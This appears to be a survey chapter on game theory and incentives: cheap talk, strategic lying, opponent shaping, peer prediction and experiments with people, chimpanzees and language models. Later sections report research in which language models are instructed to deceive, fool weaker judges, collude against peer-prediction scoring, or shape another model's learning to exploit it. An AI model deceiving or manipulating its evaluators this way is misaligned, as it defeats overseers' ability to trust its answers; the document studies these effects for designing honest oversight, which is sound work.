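A simpler way to use two forecasters is to have one recommend an action and the other forecast its result. The first is rewarded for how good the result is, and the second for how accurate the forecast is. Both have a reason to be honest even if they know different things. The drawback is that someone has to put a number on how good the result was, whereas in Hudson's method the decision maker only compares forecasts. But judging one actual result may be easier than comparing long lists of possible results. A forecaster in Hudson's method may also gain by finding actions whose forecasts merely look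 good. Both methods need a result that someone can observe. Without one, designers sometimes reward reporters for agreeing with each other.

### When free talk is believable

An agent can also influence another by announcing what it intends to do. Game theorists call such a message *cheap talk* if sending it doesn't itself reduce the speaker's payoff or bind the speaker to do what it announced. Whether the listener should believe the message depends on what the speaker would gain by lying.

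In a coordination game, a speaker who says "I will play A" wants to be believed only if the statement is true. If the listener responds with A, the speaker does best to play A too. Talk works equally well in an anti-coordination game, where the listener responds with the other action.

In matching pennies, an evader who says "I will play A" hopes the matcher will play A, so that the evader can win by playing B. Crawford's (1998) *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* explains why talk is useless when interests are exactly opposed. If the listener could do better by responding to a message, the speaker would do worse and wouldn't send it. In equilibrium the listener therefore ignores all messages, and both players still average zero.

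In the battle of the sexes, the player who speaks has the advantage. If agent 1 announces its favourite action and agent 2 believes it, agent 1 gets 3 and agent 2 gets 2, as with perfect prediction. The listener also does better than in the mixed equilibrium, but would rather be the speaker. Charness notes that the outcome depends on which player sends the message.

A driver in *Chicken* can say "I will go straight". If the other driver believes this and swerves, the speaker does best by going straight, which gives the speaker 1 and the listener −1. But a driver who planned to swerve would say the same thing, because swerving is worth 0 if the other driver also swerves and −1 if the other driver goes straight. The listener therefore learns less from the announcement than in the battle of the sexes, where an agent that planned to play B would only cause a mismatch by announcing A.

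### When both agents can talk

If both agents in the battle of the sexes announce their own favourites, the announcements conflict. Crawford describes a model by Joseph Farrell in which the two agents make announcements at the same time, possibly over several rounds. They do what they announced if their announcements ever agree, and play the mixed equilibrium if they still conflict after the last round.

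With the payoffs used earlier, suppose there is one round and each agent announces its own favourite with probability r. An agent that announces its favourite gets 3 if the other announces the same option and 1.5 if not, for an average of 3(1 − r) + 1.5r. An agent that announces the other's favourite gets 2 if the other announces it too and 1.5 if not, for an average of 2r + 1.5(1 − r). The averages are equal when r = 3/4, and each agent then earns an average of 1.875 instead of 1.5.

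With a second round, an initial conflict does less harm, so each agent announces its favourite 90 percent of the time in the first round and earns about 1.99. With a third round, each earns almost exactly 2. Their average never exceeds 2, the payoff from accepting the other's favourite, however many rounds they add. Two agents that follow a shared coin flip average 2.5. Talk helps these agents, but they lose part of the gain by holding out for their own favourites.

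### Experiments on talking before a game

In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game* (1989), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues tested how much communication helps players who want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Players could send only a non-binding message saying which action they planned to take. According to Agranov, in *Communication in Games*, players coordinated in 48 percent of games without messages, 55 percent when both players sent one, and 95 percent when only one randomly chosen player could send one. Cooper and colleagues also found that players coordinated more often with three rounds of two-way messages than with one, as Farrell's model predicts.

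One-way messages helped players coordinate much less in *Chicken*. In an experiment by Duffy and Feltovich that Agranov describes, players reached one of the two pure equilibria 48 percent of the time without messages and 53 percent with them. This fits the argument that a driver would say "straight" whatever it planned to do. Another possible reason is that some players were aiming for both to swerve, which was the efficient outcome in this version of the game, rather than for an equilibrium.

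Letting both players send messages can work better than letting only one when they agree on the best outcome but doubt that the other will aim for it. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare brings a smaller but certain reward. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in coordination games*, found that in a game where one action was less risky, two-way messages always led to the better equilibrium, while one-way messages did not always do so. Presumably, each player's message reassures the other. But in the later experiments that Agranov surveyed, one-way messages were highly effective in stag hunts, and the results for two-way messages varied more.

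The effect of talk also depends on who benefits. In one of Agranov's own experiments, talk helped much less when only one player gained from moving to the efficient outcome of a stag hunt than when both did. Another experiment in the survey used groups of three, where one person had to volunteer for a costly task or everyone would suffer. One member could send a message beforehand, and usually said they would not volunteer. One of the others then tended to do it, so the group did slightly better on average, but all of the gain went to the sender.

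People who can describe their own preferences tend to exaggerate them. Players did this in a battle of the sexes where each privately knew how much they would gain from each outcome. When their claims differed, they most often chose the favourite of the player who had claimed the stronger interest. Free conversation still raised coordination to 85 percent and nearly doubled their payoffs, so even partly false messages can help players coordinate.

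### Lying about an attack

Equilibrium theory predicts that opponents ignore each other's messages, yet armies work hard to mislead their enemies. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) begins with the 1944 invasion of France, when the Allies pretended they would attack at Calais and then landed in Normandy. The slides for *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* simplify this example to a game in which the Allies get 2 for attacking an undefended Calais, 1 for attacking an undefended Normandy and −1 for attacking a defended place. The Germans lose whatever the Allies gain.

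Without messages, the Germans defend Calais 60 percent of the time in equilibrium. The Allies attack it only 40 percent of the time, although it is the better target, and their average payoff is 0.2. A feint at Calais followed by an attack on Normandy is therefore worthwhile only if it makes the Germans defend Calais more than 60 percent of the time, and a free message would not have this effect on rational Germans who knew the game.

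Crawford's model allows some of the players to be less than fully rational. Ordinary matching pennies shows the main effect. Suppose the evader says "A", and 20 percent of matchers believe it and play A. The rational matchers can offset this by playing A only 37.5 percent of the time. Matchers as a whole then play A half the time, so the evader averages zero whatever it does, and the rational matchers protect the gullible ones without aiming to.

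If 70 percent of matchers believe the message, there are too few rational ones to offset them. The evader says "A", plays B and averages 0.4, because it beats every believer and loses only to the rational matchers, who foresee the lie. Crawford finds both kinds of equilibrium in the full model, and in neither does a lie fool the rational players. The liar therefore gains from the mistakes of players who aren't rational, and an agent that wants to lie profitably has to know how common those mistakes are.

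### Steering another agent's learning

An agent that learns from experience usually treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings and does more of whatever has worked. Such an agent is called a *naive learner*. A more sophisticated agent can choose its actions partly to influence what the naive learner does later, which is called *opponent shaping*.

The first well-known method was LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent predicts how the opponent's strategy would change after one small learning step, then changes its own strategy to do well after that step.

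Suppose that in matching pennies the matcher plays A with probability p and the evader with probability q. The matcher's average payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the evader's is the negative of this. A naive evader whose learning step has size η changes q by −2η(2p − 1), so it plays A less often if the matcher favours A. If the matcher puts this change into its own payoff, it gets

(2p − 1)(2q − 1) − 4η(2p − 1)².

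The added term is largest when p = 1/2, so the LOLA matcher has a reason to keep p close to 1/2. Two naive learners cycle in this game, but a LOLA agent slows its own changes in strategy, and the cycles shrink towards the equilibrium. In a coordination game with payoffs of 1 and 0, the same calculation adds η(2p − 1)², which is largest when p is 0 or 1. The agent then has a reason to settle on one action, so that its partner can learn to match it.

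LOLA looks only one step ahead. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), it also assumes that the agent knows how its opponent learns, and LOLA's calculations are very sensitive to noise. Later methods let an agent discover by trial and error how its play affects an opponent over many learning steps. M-FOS, from 2022, uses one part of the agent to play and another to influence the opponent's learning. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) combines these parts in a single network with a memory that carries over from one game to the next, and tests it on games that include repeated matching pennies.

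*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reduces shaping to a simpler rule. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is for an agent than the agent's average action in the same situation. A naive learner strengthens actions according to their own advantage, A₁. The new method uses

A₁ + βγ × (the agent's past advantages) × A₂,

where A₂ is the opponent's advantage from the current round, β sets the strength of the shaping and γ is the weight given to the future. The past advantages count for less the older they are. If the agent has done well so far, the rule favours actions that help the opponent, and if it has done badly, actions that hurt the opponent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned something close to *tit for tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. The paper also proves that LOLA implicitly follows a rule of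 the same kind.

In a game like matching pennies, where one player gains what the other loses, A₂ equals −A₁. The rule then becomes A₁ × (1 − βγ × the agent's past advantages). As long as the past advantages aren't too large, the agent learns more slowly when it has been doing well and faster when it has been doing badly. The two agents have no shared gain to work towards, so the part of the rule that rewards an opponent for good behaviour serves little purpose.

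### Shaping a language model

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether one language model can shape another's behavior. Both agents were copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, trained with their game payoffs as the reward. The naive learner saw only the last round and was updated after every 20-round game. The shaper played five games in a row against the same learner, saw a running count of all the outcomes, and was updated only after the fifth game. It could therefore benefit from losing early rounds if this made the learner easier to exploit later.

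After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows the average payoff per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| *Chicken* | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, the shaper won more than 99 percent of rounds. The two players matched on heads and on tails equally often, so the shaper wasn't getting the learner to play one side all the time. The learner must have been following a pattern the shaper could anticipate, since no strategy wins more than half the time against independent fair coin tosses.

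In *Chicken*, two naive learners always ended up with one swerving and the other going straight, but which one swerved varied from run to run. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and the learner adapted by swerving. A driver who announces "I will go straight" hopes for the same effect, but the shaper achieved it without the learner having to believe an announcement. In the stag hunt, by contrast, both agents gained. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stag.

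The researchers checked whether the shaper was winning only because it saw more of the history. Giving a naive learner a summary of the current game's past rounds did not produce the same results. The shaper also did well against learners that started with different habits, averaging between 0.96 and 0.99 in matching pennies. But all the experiments used one small model, which could only pick actions, not talk. The shaper also always faced a naive opponent, and two shapers in *Chicken* might both refuse to swerve, each waiting for the other to learn.

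Tossing a private coin every round would protect a learner in matching pennies but hurt it in the stag hunt, because a partner can't teach it to coordinate if its choices never respond to the partner's actions.

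## Paying agents to agree as a way to get honest reports

Often a report can't be scored against an observable result, or finding that result takes as much work as the original job. Nobody can verify whether a restaurant was pleasant, and a teacher who checks every grade that students give each other does as much work as if she had graded the essays herself. A designer can instead pay two reporters when their answers agree. Each reporter then prefers to match the other, and the designer hopes that the truth will be the easiest answer to match on.

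### The ESP Game

The simplest rule of this kind is *output agreement*, which pays both reporters a fixed amount if their answers match and nothing otherwise. Von Ahn and Dabbish (2004), in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, used it to get people to label pictures, which computers could not yet do well. Their ESP Game pairs strangers at random and shows both the same image. The players can't communicate. Each types words until both have typed the same one, which earns them points and brings up the next image. They get a large bonus for agreeing on 15 images in two and a half minutes.

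The game's only instruction to players is to "think like each other", and nobody is asked to describe the image. The image is all they have in common, so it provides the focal points, and the word they agree on is usually a good label. In four months, 13,630 people produced about 1.27 million labels for nearly 294,000 images.

Pairs often agree first on a very general word, such as "man", so the game bans each agreed word for later pairs who see the same image. Those pairs have to match each other while differing from earlier pairs, which makes their labels more specific.

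Players could also match without looking at the image. If a popular website told everyone to type "a" every time, pairs who followed this advice would agree immediately. Von Ahn and Dabbish suggest watching for a sudden drop in the time pairs take to agree, and then pairing players with recordings of earlier games instead of live partners. The game could also ban a pair's answer for the rest of their session and accept a label only after several pairs have agreed on it.

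### Honest reporting as one equilibrium among several

Suppose two students grade the same essay as good or poor, and each earns 1 if their grades agree. The probabilities below come from an example in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016). In 40 percent of cases both students find the essay good, in 30 percent both find it poor, and in the remaining 30 percent they disagree, equally often in each direction.

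If the other student is honest, a student who finds the essay good and says so will match with probability 0.4/0.55, or about 73 percent. A student who finds it poor and says so will match with probability 0.3/0.45, or about 67 percent. Neither gains by lying, so honest reporting is an equilibrium, and each student earns 0.7 on average. But calling every essay good is also an equilibrium, in which each student earns 1 without having to read anything.

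A student's opinion affects her pay only because it helps her predict the grade the other student will give. She can match an honest partner 55 percent of the time by always saying "good", so reading the essay adds 0.15 to her expected pay. If that isn't enough to make the effort worthwhile, she won't read the essay, even when her partner does.

A reporter with an unusual opinion may earn more by lying if she is paid to agree with others. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, give an example in which a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A buyer has an 85 percent chance of a good experience if the quality is high and a 45 percent chance if it is low, or 65 percent overall. A buyer who has a bad experience should think less of the product, but still expect the next buyer to have a 54 percent chance of a good experience. If she is paid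 for agreeing with that buyer, and expects him to report honestly, she will earn more on average by reporting a good experience.

Her experience isn't useful to her as a forecast here, because her best report is "good" whatever happened. Output agreement encourages honest reports only if, whatever one reporter observes, the other is most likely to have observed the same thing. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls this the self-dominating assumption.

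### Scoring a forecast instead of a match

In 2005, Miller and colleagues published a solution called *peer prediction*. The company uses each buyer's report to forecast what another buyer will report, and pays the first buyer according to how accurate that forecast is. It puts the probability that the other buyer will report a good experience at 71 percent if the first buyer reports a good one, and at 54 percent if she reports a bad one.

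With the log score, a buyer who had a bad experience and says so gets an average of

0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69.

If she falsely reports a good experience, the company makes its forecast too optimistic, and she gets

0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75.

Honesty is also better for a buyer who had a good experience, since her payment averages −0.60 if she is honest and −0.67 if she lies. The company can add a constant to the payments to make them positive, and multiply them by another to make up for the buyer's effort. The buyer no longer has to predict anyone, since the company does it for her.

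Honest reporting is still not the only equilibrium. If every buyer reports a good experience, the company's forecast of 71 percent is always followed by a good report, and each buyer scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 for honest buyers. Miller and colleagues point out that the company can make each buyer fund another buyer's payment, so that the group can't gain money by colluding. But buyers who always say "good" would still avoid the effort of forming an opinion. The company can also make collusion harder by choosing each buyer's partner at random after the reports are in.

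The company has to know how common each quality is and how often each leads to a good experience, and the buyers have to share those beliefs. The company can estimate both from past ratings. It is harder to get honest reports when a reporter knows something else that helps predict the other report. Miller and colleagues mention Canice Prendergast's model of "yes men", in which an employee has an opinion about a plan and some idea of what the boss will think of it. If the employee's pay depends on the boss's view, no scoring rule can extract the employee's own opinion alone, and the employee will at least partly repeat what the boss is likely to say.

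### Subtracting agreement across different tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use the fact that reporters often judge many similar things. Suppose two students both grade one essay, and each also grades an essay that the other doesn't see. In the simplest version of the rule, a student's reward is

1 if their grades for the shared essay agree, minus 1 if their grades for the two separate essays agree.

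Each student therefore has a matching stake of 1 for the same essay and −1 for different essays. Always saying "good" produces agreement in both cases, so it earns nothing. The table uses the same probabilities as before.

| What the students do | Agreement on the shared essay | Agreement on separate essays | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
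| One honest, one always says "good" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Both toss fair coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One honest, one says the opposite of what she thinks | 0.30 | 0.495 | −0.195 |

The rule also rewards a buyer who had a bad experience for reporting it honestly. If she falsely reports a good one, her chance of agreeing with another report on the same product rises from 46 to 54 percent, but her chance of agreeing with a report on a different product rises from 35 to 65 percent. Each of her reports counts once toward the reward for the first kind of agreement and once toward the deduction for the second, so on average she earns about 0.11 by being honest and loses about 0.11 by lying.

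How much honest reporters earn depends on the mix of good and bad essays. If each student grades correctly with probability p and a fraction g of the essays are good, the average reward per essay is 2(2p − 1)²g(1 − g). For students who are right 80 percent of the time, this is 0.18 if half the essays are good and only about 0.065 if 90 percent are. In the second case, the designer has to pay almost three times as much per unit of reward to cover the same effort.

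Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that there are two possible answers and that a reporter who makes an effort is right at least half the time. They also assume that reporters make mistakes independently, that tasks look alike until someone examines them, and that reporters don't know who their partners are. The designer doesn't need to know how accurate anyone is, only a rough limit on how common each answer can be. Under these conditions, making an effort and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and no one earns more in any other equilibrium. Two students who both reverse all their grades earn just as much. But if there is even a small chance that a partner is someone who always makes an effort and reports honestly, the honest equilibrium is essentially the only one.

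### More than two answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, reporters can sometimes gain by treating similar answers as the same. Suppose two people label photographs, and the table gives the probability of each pair of honest labels.

| | Ape | Monkey | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Monkey | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Leopard | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Two honest reporters agree 56 percent of the time when they report on the same photograph and 34 percent of the time when they report on different ones, so they earn the difference, 0.22. If both call every monkey an ape, these rates rise to 80 and 52 percent, and they earn 0.28.

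Shnayder and colleagues solve this with a rule called *Correlated Agreement*, which counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often than they would by chance. The probability that one person says "ape" and the other says "monkey" is 0.12, while chance would give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so this pair counts as a match. Honest reporters now earn 0.28 too, and they gain nothing by merging the two labels.

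Agents who merge "ape" and "monkey" into one answer lose no payment, because the two labels match exactly the same answers. With grades from one to five, a one might match only ones and twos, while a two also matches threes, so a grader who merged ones and twos would lose payment. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) states that, in general, honest reporting is strictly best against an honest partner if no two answers match exactly the same set of answers.

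The condition that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs often fails in practice. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave each other on 104 questions. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

Correlated Agreement requires the designer to know which pairs of answers tend to occur together, but not how strongly they are correlated. If there are many tasks, the designer can identify these pairs from the reports themselves. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no strategy then earns much more than honest reporting, even though the reporters' own answers affect the estimate.

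### Agreeing on something irrelevant

All these rules assume the reporters have nothing to agree on except the answer the designer wants. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that students can see how long an essay is without reading it. Suppose half the essays are long, and two students call the long ones good and the short ones poor. They always agree on the shared essay and agree on separate essays half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays them 0.5, while honest students, who have to read the essays, get 0.195.

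Gao and colleagues prove that this can defeat any rule that uses only the reports and no information about how honest opinions are distributed. Such a rule can't distinguish reports of quality from reports of length, so it can't guarantee that honesty pays best. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Their rule is safe if the intended answers are more strongly related across reporters, and vary more across tasks, than anything else the reporters could use. The students' opinions don't meet this condition because two students always agree about length but often disagree about quality.

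A teacher can break the agreement by having an assistant grade some of the essays, chosen at random. Students earn a reward for agreeing with the assistant on those essays and a fixed amount on the rest. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss random checks as too wasteful on a large scale, but Gao and colleagues find that this approach may need less checking than the alternative.

Suppose the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 0.05 of reward, the assistant's opinions relate to a student's as another student's do, and the same subtraction rule scores her against the assistant. If the assistant checks a fraction x of the essays, reading earns her 0.195x more than guessing, which exceeds 0.05 when x is above about 26 percent. Now suppose students also earn the same reward for agreeing with each other whenever there is no check. Honest students get 0.195 − 0.05 = 0.145 each, while those who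 go by length get 0.5(1 − x), so honest students do better only if x is above 71 percent. The extra reward makes the teacher's problem worse because students can earn it by going by length.

It is less clear whether people actually collude. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which people reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

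### Peer prediction for language models

People who train language models also face questions whose answers they can't check. They often have another model judge the answers instead, but a capable model may learn to fool a weaker judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) replaces the judge's opinion with a form of peer prediction.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and usually much smaller model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after seeing another participant's answer. The participant that provided the help scores

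log Pr(the other's answer, given its own) − log Pr(the other's answer).

The second term doesn't depend on what the scored participant says, so it can't change that participant's incentive. With this term included, an answer that gives the expert no information scores zero. Qiu and colleagues add up these scores over the other participants. They expect honest and informative answers to score well because someone who can solve a hard problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

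The training experiment used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert, SmolLM, had only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the scoring did not use the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in 120,000 pairs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a judge with 7 billion parameters.

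They also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert gains little from an honest participant because it can work out the answer alone, whereas a weak expert has to rely on the participants' answers, so a misleading answer harms its forecast more and earns a lower score.

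The same effect makes a large expert a poor choice. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
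| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations of this kind are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. Comparing average scores with average accuracy in each subject gives a correlation of 0.50. The correlation is about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but almost zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. So a designer who can't check the answers in a subject has some reason to doubt the scores, unless the subject resembles one where scores are known to track accuracy.

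Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the participants and the expert all have the same beliefs about how answers are related. If their beliefs differ, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are many participants and experts from the same varied population. Neither result rules out collusion. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty still scored better when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

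### Reporters that make the same mistakes

Language models can agree on wrong answers without colluding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97 percent of these questions. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, did so on 99.9 percent. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so a designer can't avoid the problem just by choosing better models from different companies.

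Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Shared errors affect the payment much as essay length does. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions with 80 percent accuracy, and half the correct answers are yes. If their errors are independent, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays them 0.18 per question. If they make exactly the same errors and still say yes half the time, they always agree and earn 0.5, the same as two models that are never wrong. Exact copies would earn this at any level of accuracy, so the reward would give a designer no evidence that their answers were true.

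A model that is more accurate than its peers can even lose by telling the truth. Suppose a test has four-option questions, and each option is right equally often. On one question, the model has found the right answer but expects a peer to choose a tempting wrong one with probability 0.7 and the right one with probability 0.2. After subtracting the 0.25 agreement expected across different questions, the model earns −0.05 on average for reporting the right answer and 0.45 for reporting the tempting wrong one. Like the employee who knows what the boss will think, the model gains by predicting its peer's error and repeating it.

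In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Paying the best model to agree with the others would give it a reason to abandon some of its correct answers.

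Qiu and colleagues tested whether their method only rewards similarity to the majority. They used three families of models, with an honest and a deceptive version of each, and small experts still detected deception better than large ones. But the deceptive models had instructions to mislead, so the test didn't cover honest models that share a false belief. To detect such beliefs, a designer still needs some questions with known answers.

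## What people, animals and AI systems do in these games

Real players of games like matching pennies often deviate from the mixed equilibrium, and an opponent who knows the pattern in their deviations can exploit it. Most of the experiments use matching pennies or hide-and-seek, and some recent ones use language models as players.

### Matching pennies with one large prize

If the matcher comes to prefer one of its own actions, only the evader's equilibrium behaviour should change. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested predictions of this kind on people who played each game only once. In their balanced version of matching pennies, the matcher earns the same for a match on either action. In the other version, a match on A earns four times that amount. The payoffs below are in units of the smallest prize.

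| Matching pennies with a large prize | Evader: A | Evader: B |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher: A | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Matcher: B | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In the payoff formula, the matcher's stake rises from 1 to 4 and its preference for A rises from 0 to 3. In equilibrium, the matcher still plays each action half the time, while the evader plays A only one-eighth of the time.

People stayed close to equilibrium in the balanced version. With the large prize, 96 percent of the matchers chose A. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses this result as a benchmark for language models.

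The matchers' choice makes sense because, against an evader who is equally likely to play either action, they earn 4.5 on average from A and 1.5 from B. A remains the better choice unless evaders play it less than one time in eight, and evaders who sometimes make mistakes may well play it more often. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, fitted a model in which players dislike risk and usually, but not always, choose the better action. The model explained the results of several such games very well, with players about as averse to risk as people are in auctions and lotteries.

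An evader who knew about the 96 percent could play B and earn 1.96 on average, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium. Because nearly all matchers make the same choice, predicting each one perfectly would add only 0.04, compared with 0.5 in equilibrium.

Experience may help people play closer to equilibrium. Foster notes that professional tennis players and penalty takers, who play often and for high stakes, come closer to it than people in laboratories do.

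### Chimpanzees at a touch screen

*Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which pairs of chimpanzees played three games of this kind for food. Each animal touched a square on the left or right of its own screen. The matcher won if both chose the same side, and the evader won if they chose different sides. Neither knew the other's payoffs, but each saw the other's choice after every round.

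Only the matcher's payoffs differed from game to game. The matchers should therefore have chosen the right-hand square half the time in all three games, and on average they roughly did. The evaders should have chosen it 50, 75 and 80 percent of the time, and they chose it 50, 73 and 79 percent of the time.

Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, played the third game under similar rules. Their choices were on average 13.5 percentage points from equilibrium, while the chimpanzees' were 2 points away. The chimpanzees had played many more rounds, but they were still closer to equilibrium than the people when Martin and colleagues counted only their first 400 rounds, the number the people played.

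Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees compete with each other constantly and have kept skills that humans partly gave up in favour of language. But the groups also differed in other ways. The chimpanzees were mothers playing their own offspring, and they worked for food. The people were strangers, and those in Japan had no financial incentive.

Playing each action with the right frequency doesn't make a player unpredictable. A player who alternates between left and right every round chooses each half the time, but an opponent who notices the pattern can win every round. A learning model based on the opponent's past choices and the player's role predicted the chimpanzees' choices better than the people's. The chimpanzees seem to have reached equilibrium frequencies by reacting strongly to each other, and an opponent that understood those reactions could have exploited them. The comparison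 with people leaves out the quarter of chimpanzee sessions in which an animal strongly favoured one side of the screen.

Matchers also responded faster than evaders. One explanation is that players copy another's movement automatically, so evaders have to suppress the urge. Martin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's tendency to match disappeared when both players wore blindfolds.

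### Hide-and-seek with labelled boxes

Hide-and-seek is matching pennies with more places to choose from. Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller told students that an opponent had hidden a prize in one of four boxes in a row, marked A, B, A, A. The students could open one box. Other students decided where to hide the prize. In equilibrium both sides choose at random and the seeker wins 25 percent of the time.

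Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, give the results for 53 hiders and 62 seekers.

| Share choosing each box | A | B | A | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders | 9% | 36% | 40% | 15% |
| Seekers | 13% | 31% | 45% | 11% |

Hiders and seekers both favoured the third box, the only one that was neither at an end nor marked differently. The hiders presumably thought it was inconspicuous, but the seekers looked there even more often, and a randomly paired seeker would have won 32 percent of the time.

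Both sides could have done better if they had known these percentages. A seeker who always opened the third box would have won 40 percent of the time, and a hider who always used the last box would have lost only 11 percent of the time. If winning is worth 1, predicting the opponent's choice perfectly would add another 0.60 for the seeker and 0.11 for the hider.

Rubinstein and Tversky also ran versions in which the hidden object was a mine, so the hider wanted the seeker to open the right box and became the matcher. The advantage then went to the hiders, whereas seekers would have kept it if people simply found seeking easier than hiding. With boxes marked A, A, B, A, matchers chose the central A more often than their opponents did in both versions. When there was a treasure, 51 percent of seekers and 35 percent of hiders chose that box. When there was a mine, 36 percent of seekers and 39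 percent of hiders chose it.

Crawford and Iriberri explain this with level-k reasoning. Suppose a level-0 player is drawn to the boxes that stand out. A level-1 hider avoids those boxes and picks the central A. A level-2 seeker expects this and looks there. If most people reason at the first three or four levels, both hiders and seekers often choose the central A, but seekers choose it more often.

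### The same labels for matching and for differing

The explanation depends on what a level-0 player finds attractive, which is hard to observe. In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) tested the explanation by using the same labels in different games. They showed pairs of students a row of four or eight labelled boxes, one of which was clearly the odd one out, such as "love" in a set with "hate", "detest" and "dislike". The order of the boxes varied from pair to pair.

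Eighty students played games in which both players wanted to match and games in which both wanted to differ. Another 200 played hide-and-seek. Nobody learned any results until the end, when one game from each part counted for money. Each player in a successful pair earned £5 in the first group, and the winner earned £10 in hide-and-seek. The table shows how often players chose the odd one out. The hide-and-seek figures come from the first half of the sessions, before students swapped roles.

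| Player's aim | Four boxes | Eight boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Match a partner who also wants to match | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Differ from a partner who also wants to differ | 22.8% | 15.4% |
| Find a hider | 27.5% | 25.3% |
| Avoid a seeker | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Random choice | 25.0% | 12.5% |

When both players wanted to match, they used the odd one out as a focal point, choosing it often enough that two partners would both pick it more than half the time, even with eight boxes. When both wanted to differ, they chose it about as often as expected by chance, and their other choices showed no clear pattern. Two such players would have differed about 75 percent of the time with four boxes and 87 percent with eight, roughly the same as if they had chosen at random.

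Level-k reasoning doesn't fit these results if level-0 players behave alike in every game. The choices of players who wanted to match imply that level-0 players favour the odd one out, so at each higher level at least one of the other three kinds of player should choose it. At level 1, for instance, the seeker chooses it, and at level 2 the player who wants to differ from a like-minded partner does. Averaged over those three kinds, players should therefore choose the odd one out at least a third of the time. Allowing for errors lowers that minimum to 31 percent with four boxes and 28 percent with eight, but the actual averages were 22 and 16 percent.

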